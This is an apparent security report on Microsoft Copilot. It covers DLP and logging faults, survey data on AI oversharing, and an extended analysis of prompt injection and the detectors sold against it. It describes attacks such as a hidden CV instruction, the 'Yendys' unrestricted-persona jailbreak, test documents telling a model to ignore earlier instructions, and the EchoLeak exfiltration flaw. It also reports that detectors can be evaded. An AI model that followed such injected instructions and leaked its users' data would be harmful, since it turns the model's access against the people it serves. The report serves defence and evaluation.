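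Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, also had logging problems. For about four weeks from late August 2025, it failed to log some changes administrators made to agents' sharing and authentication settings, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 Datadog found that two of the four kinds of event it had reported were not being logged reliably.

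### The confidential emails of early 2026

A second fault affected DLP itself. On 21 January 2026 customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labelled confidential, even though they had set up rules against it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service notice CW1226324 and blamed a "code issue". The fault affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

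Microsoft told the BBC that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", according to Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. The users had written the emails themselves. If the payroll clerk had emailed the salaries to a manager, Copilot could have summarized that message for the clerk but not for the engineer. TahawulTech reported that England's National Health Service, whose IT support site carried the notice, also told the BBC that the emails' contents stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had leaked.

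So this was not oversharing in the sense of the salary example, and the direct harm was probably small, but the control still failed. Microsoft said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which may be true of the settings, but the settings had no effect on these emails. Customers had written the right rule and applied the right label, and they had no reason to suspect a problem unless they tested those two folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros remarked that Sent Items seems an easy place to check before release, since confidential messages obviously end up there.

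After the fix, the author sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. This was one test in one organization, but the result agrees with Microsoft's report that the fix worked.

### How common oversharing is

Bargury told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access, but he gave no number, and his company sells protection against this. ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026) reports that 29% of surveyed organizations said AI tools had already surfaced sensitive data that the tools shouldn't have accessed. The research firm Centiment surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in seven countries in March 2026 for ShareGate, which sells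 software for managing Microsoft 365.

In the same survey, 93% of leaders were confident that their Microsoft 365 governance could support AI responsibly. If this figure and the 29% reporting exposures cover the same respondents, at least 22% were confident even though AI had already exposed data in their organization. They may have fixed the cause, or they may not consider an occasional exposure a governance failure. The 29% covers AI tools in general, so the share for Copilot alone could be lower. It could also exclude organizations that never noticed an exposure. The company in the salary example, for instance, might not notice if the engineer kept quiet.

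The Data Security Index, Microsoft's own survey of 1,300 security professionals, found that 84% of organizations wanted to feel more confident about managing and discovering the data that people put into AI tools (Microsoft, 2024). This figure measures a broader worry about input data, whereas oversharing concerns what Copilot reveals in its responses.

The 2026 edition is more useful because it covers incidents. For Microsoft's *2026 Data Security Index* (2026), the research agency Hypothesis Group surveyed over 1,700 data security professionals in ten countries and interviewed ten more in depth. Microsoft (2026) reported that generative AI tools were involved in 32% of the organizations' data security incidents and that 47% of the security leaders were putting generative AI-specific controls in place. "Involved" could mean that Copilot revealed a file, that an employee pasted one into ChatGPT,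 or only that an AI tool was some part of the incident.

None of these surveys examined companies' permissions, so they can't show how much data is open to too many people. Microsoft's oversharing assessments collect this information inside each customer's systems. With customers' consent, Microsoft could publish totals from before and after customers cleaned up their permissions. Those totals would be much better evidence for its products than a count of audited interactions.

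## Prompt injection against AI applications

Correct permissions would keep the engineer out of the salary spreadsheet, but the payroll clerk still needs access to it, and Copilot has the same access when it works for the clerk. An outsider who can get Copilot to read their text, for example by emailing the clerk, may be able to misuse that access through prompt injection.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

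Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares this to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. People could make free long-distance calls by imitating the tones, until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, would like a similar separation for language models but see no straightforward way to build it with current designs.

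In SQL injection, a related attack on databases, an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the program's own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never runs the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting the same fix for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

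In direct injection, also called jailbreaking, the user types the attack. For example, Microsoft's documentation describes a user who tells a chatbot that it is now a character named Yendys, who has no restrictions. In indirect injection, the attack is in something the model reads. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter who asks the model to score the CV can't see the line.

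Indirect injection is usually more dangerous for a company, because the attacker's instructions run with the victim's access. It is also harder to recognize. As Hines and colleagues point out, a request to transfer fifty dollars is normal if the user typed it and an attack if it came from a document. A model may also accidentally follow instructions written for human readers.

### What Jakkal said about it

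On 6 May 2024, the day before she named prompt injection in her keynote, Jakkal wrote in her post for Microsoft that customers could use Defender for Cloud's built-in best practices to "prevent direct and indirect attacks on AI applications". She added that Defender works with Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's service for screening model inputs and outputs, and alerts security teams to jailbreaks, credential theft and leaks of sensitive data.

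Jakkal did not mention Prompt Shields, the prompt injection detector in Azure AI Content Safety, which Shiran_H named in a post for the Defender team the same day. The word "prevent" overstates what a detector can do, and Shiran_H more cautiously described the product as a way to monitor applications for signs of these attacks.

### How Prompt Shields works

Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* introduced Prompt Shields in March 2024. The tool combined an existing check on users' prompts, available since November 2023 as "jailbreak risk detection", with a new model for finding indirect attacks. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA* (Shao, 2024) reports that both became generally available in September 2024.

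The application sends the user's prompt and any documents to Prompt Shields before the language model processes them. Prompt Shields returns two true-or-false values, which show whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the request. The developer decides in advance whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a note to the record. Prompt Shields can also check text that an agent's tools return, such as a web page the agent has just opened.

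In the CV example, blocking would stop the model from scoring the CV. If the developer chose to record only, the model would still read the hidden line, and the recruiter might get a skewed score unless the application acted on the warning.

Microsoft advises customers with too many false alarms to switch from blocking to recording, or to consider exempting trusted sources from the document check. Both changes reduce protection. Exempting a customer's own document store would be a poor choice if an intruder could write to it, the kind of weakness that attack path analysis in Defender for Cloud looks for.

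### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues proposed a defence called spotlighting, which makes untrusted text look different to the model and tells the model not to obey anything that looks that way. They tried three versions:

- Delimiting puts markers before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a special character between the words.
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

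The test used 1,000 generated documents, each with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. Three GPT models, the newest from June 2023, were asked to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer.

Without protection, more than half of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarized text and 8.0% when it answered questions. Encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%, respectively, but these figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was bad at reading encoded text, so the researchers recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

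All the attacks were also variations on one simple request, and nobody adapted them to the defence. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concluded that spotlighting would probably work poorly against some kinds of attack.

Microsoft now offers the encoding version as a preview within Prompt Shields, off by default. Microsoft doesn't charge separately for it, but encoding makes documents longer, which can raise the cost of running the model and push large files over the size limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, which may confuse users.

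### Turning detections into alerts

Defender for Cloud combines detections from Prompt Shields with Microsoft's information about known threats and with unusual activity in the application. The resulting alerts appear in Defender XDR, alongside alerts about employees' devices and accounts. Shiran_H shows an incident with three alerts, for a jailbreak attempt, credential theft and a leak of sensitive data. All three came from the same IP address and concerned the same AI service. Together they look like an intrusion, though an analyst might dismiss the jailbreak alert alone as someone playing with a chatbot.

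This feature began as a limited preview in May 2024. In March 2025, LouAdesida announced more detections, including one for "wallet abuse", in which an attacker runs up a company's AI bill. LouAdesida also gave 1 May as the date for general release.

These alerts cover applications that customers build. In November 2024, Microsoft previewed a separate detector for direct and indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The detector is part of Purview's Communication Compliance, which checks employees' messages for policy violations. Its findings also go to Insider Risk Management, where LouAdesida says administrators can compare them with the employee's other activity.

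Treating the user as a risk makes sense in a direct attack, where the person who typed the prompt is the suspect, but in an indirect attack the employee is the victim. If a payroll clerk asked Copilot to summarize an email containing malicious instructions, a system for spotting risky insiders could raise the clerk's risk level and restrict their access. An administrator should check where the suspicious text came from before treating an employee as a threat.

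LouAdesida's customer example is Mia Labs, which used Defender for Cloud to protect its AI agent, Mia. Microsoft says the company resisted "multiple jailbreak attempts" as a result. Microsoft does not say how many, and any count would leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The model might also have refused some of the requests without Defender.

### Why most alerts can be false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If an application receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

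- True alerts: 90% of 100 is 90.
- False alerts: 1% of 999,900 is 9,999.
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 840 hours. Linking alerts to other evidence makes the job manageable. Suppose that half of the real alerts, but only 1% of the false ones, come with a second warning sign, such as a credential theft alert from the same address. An analyst who starts with those has about 145 alerts to read, and 45 of them, or 31%, are real. The other 45 detected attacks are still among the unread alerts, so linking helps the analyst decide what to read first but doesn't find every attack. The second sign also has to be independent, because two detectors that react to the same odd wording will make many of the same mistakes.

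Linking helps much less when the application blocks requests automatically, because it must allow or block each one before the other evidence arrives. In the example, it would block 9,999 legitimate prompts.

A published test of Microsoft's service suggests fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that on unfamiliar datasets, Azure AI Content Safety caught 58.5% of attacks, 88% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and its overall accuracy was 98.3%. If these figures describe one pooled set of prompts, about 3% of the prompts were attacks, and the service wrongly flagged roughly 0.3% of the harmless ones.

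At those rates, the hypothetical application would get about 58 true alerts and 2,800 false ones, so only 2% of its alerts would be real. That share falls from 88% to 2% only because attacks are much rarer in the example than in the test. Microsoft says it continually updates Prompt Shields, so the current version may do better.

### How well detectors work on real documents

Error rates also depend heavily on what the detector reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen downloadable detectors, not including Prompt Shields, on the text that AI agents receive from their tools. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest suspicion score to a harmless message confirming a password change.

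The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand inputs from the first benchmark. A detector from Horizon Labs, trained on agent-style text, caught 82.2% and 100% of attacks in two agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. These detection rates are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed and a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

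Contracts are especially difficult for prompt injection detectors because they are full of legitimate instructions. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) ran eleven open detectors on 683 untampered commercial contracts. Two detectors flagged more than 90% of the contracts, while five simple text-matching rules flagged 0.29%. Researchers have also got injected instructions past many such detectors, most recently Heimann and colleagues in November 2026.

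General-purpose models did much better in the same study. Claude Opus 4.8, given a prompt explaining what to look for, raised no false alarms. In another setup, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every contract and Opus checked only what Haiku flagged. This combination caught 90% of the planted attempts to direct the review, again with no false alarms, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything.

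Web pages are harder even for newer models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the frontier model with the fewest false alarms, Opus 5.5, still flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages. In 74% of the study's cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model identified the attack when asked to look for one. This is a good reason to check for attacks separately, since a model working on a task may follow an instruction it would otherwise recognize as hostile.

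A customer can't infer from these results how Prompt Shields will perform on its own invoices or support tickets. Liu recommends testing detectors on the application's own data. A customer could do this by running Prompt Shields for a few weeks in the mode that only records detections and adding some harmless test attacks.

### The EchoLeak flaw

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have made Copilot send out potentially valuable information from a targeted user or organization without the user doing anything. Permissions, labels and DLP rules could limit the data Copilot could leak, but a senior manager's Copilot would normally have access to a great deal.

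Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June, that lists exploitation as "none". There is therefore no known harm to customers, but CISA made its assessment three days after disclosure, and an earlier attack could have gone undetected.

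EchoLeak shows that prompt injection could threaten data in a widely used product, even one whose maker sells defences against it. The case also supports fixing the system around the model, because Microsoft could close this flaw centrally without first making the model immune to injected instructions.

### Whether anyone can eliminate it

A month later, Microsoft (2025) described indirect injection as an inherent risk of modern language models and set out several layers of defence. It called Prompt Shields and spotlighting "probabilistic", meaning they make attacks less likely to succeed but can miss some. Other layers are "deterministic" and can guarantee that a particular attack fails. For example, Microsoft blocks certain untrusted links that could carry data out of Copilot, regardless of what the model writes. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user must approve and send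 it.

Microsoft wrote that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". This is easier to defend than Jakkal's use of the word "prevent" the year before. It also makes the detector less important, because a well-designed application should stay safe when the detector misses an injection.

David C of the NCSC reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, writing that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and warned readers about products that claim to stop it. David C suggests that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then search the company's files or send messages. A language model may be a bad choice, David C suggests, for an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

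Microsoft and David C agree that filters will miss attacks. It is unclear how much usefulness customers must give up to make those misses harmless. People want an assistant that can read their email, look things up and reply, but David C's rule would forbid much of that whenever the email comes from outside. Asking the user to approve each action preserves more usefulness, but it adds work and depends on the user reading what they approve. Microsoft is researching ways to track where information came from and restrict what an agent may do with it. These could prevent specific attacks without fixing the model's underlying confusion.

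In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, OWASP ranked it as the biggest risk to language model applications for the third year in a row. But it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

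OWASP says few successful attacks of this kind reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but attackers may also have had easier methods, such as stolen passwords. The ranking measures what practitioners worry about, so a company deciding how much to spend should also give some weight to the low incident count. OWASP advises companies to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

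Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice from July, announced that Defender for Office 365 would check incoming email for injected instructions. The feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive licences. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that it quarantines suspicious messages as high-confidence phishing before they reach a mailbox. The filter could stop a malicious email to the payroll clerk, but not instructions on a web page that the clerk asks an assistant to summarize.
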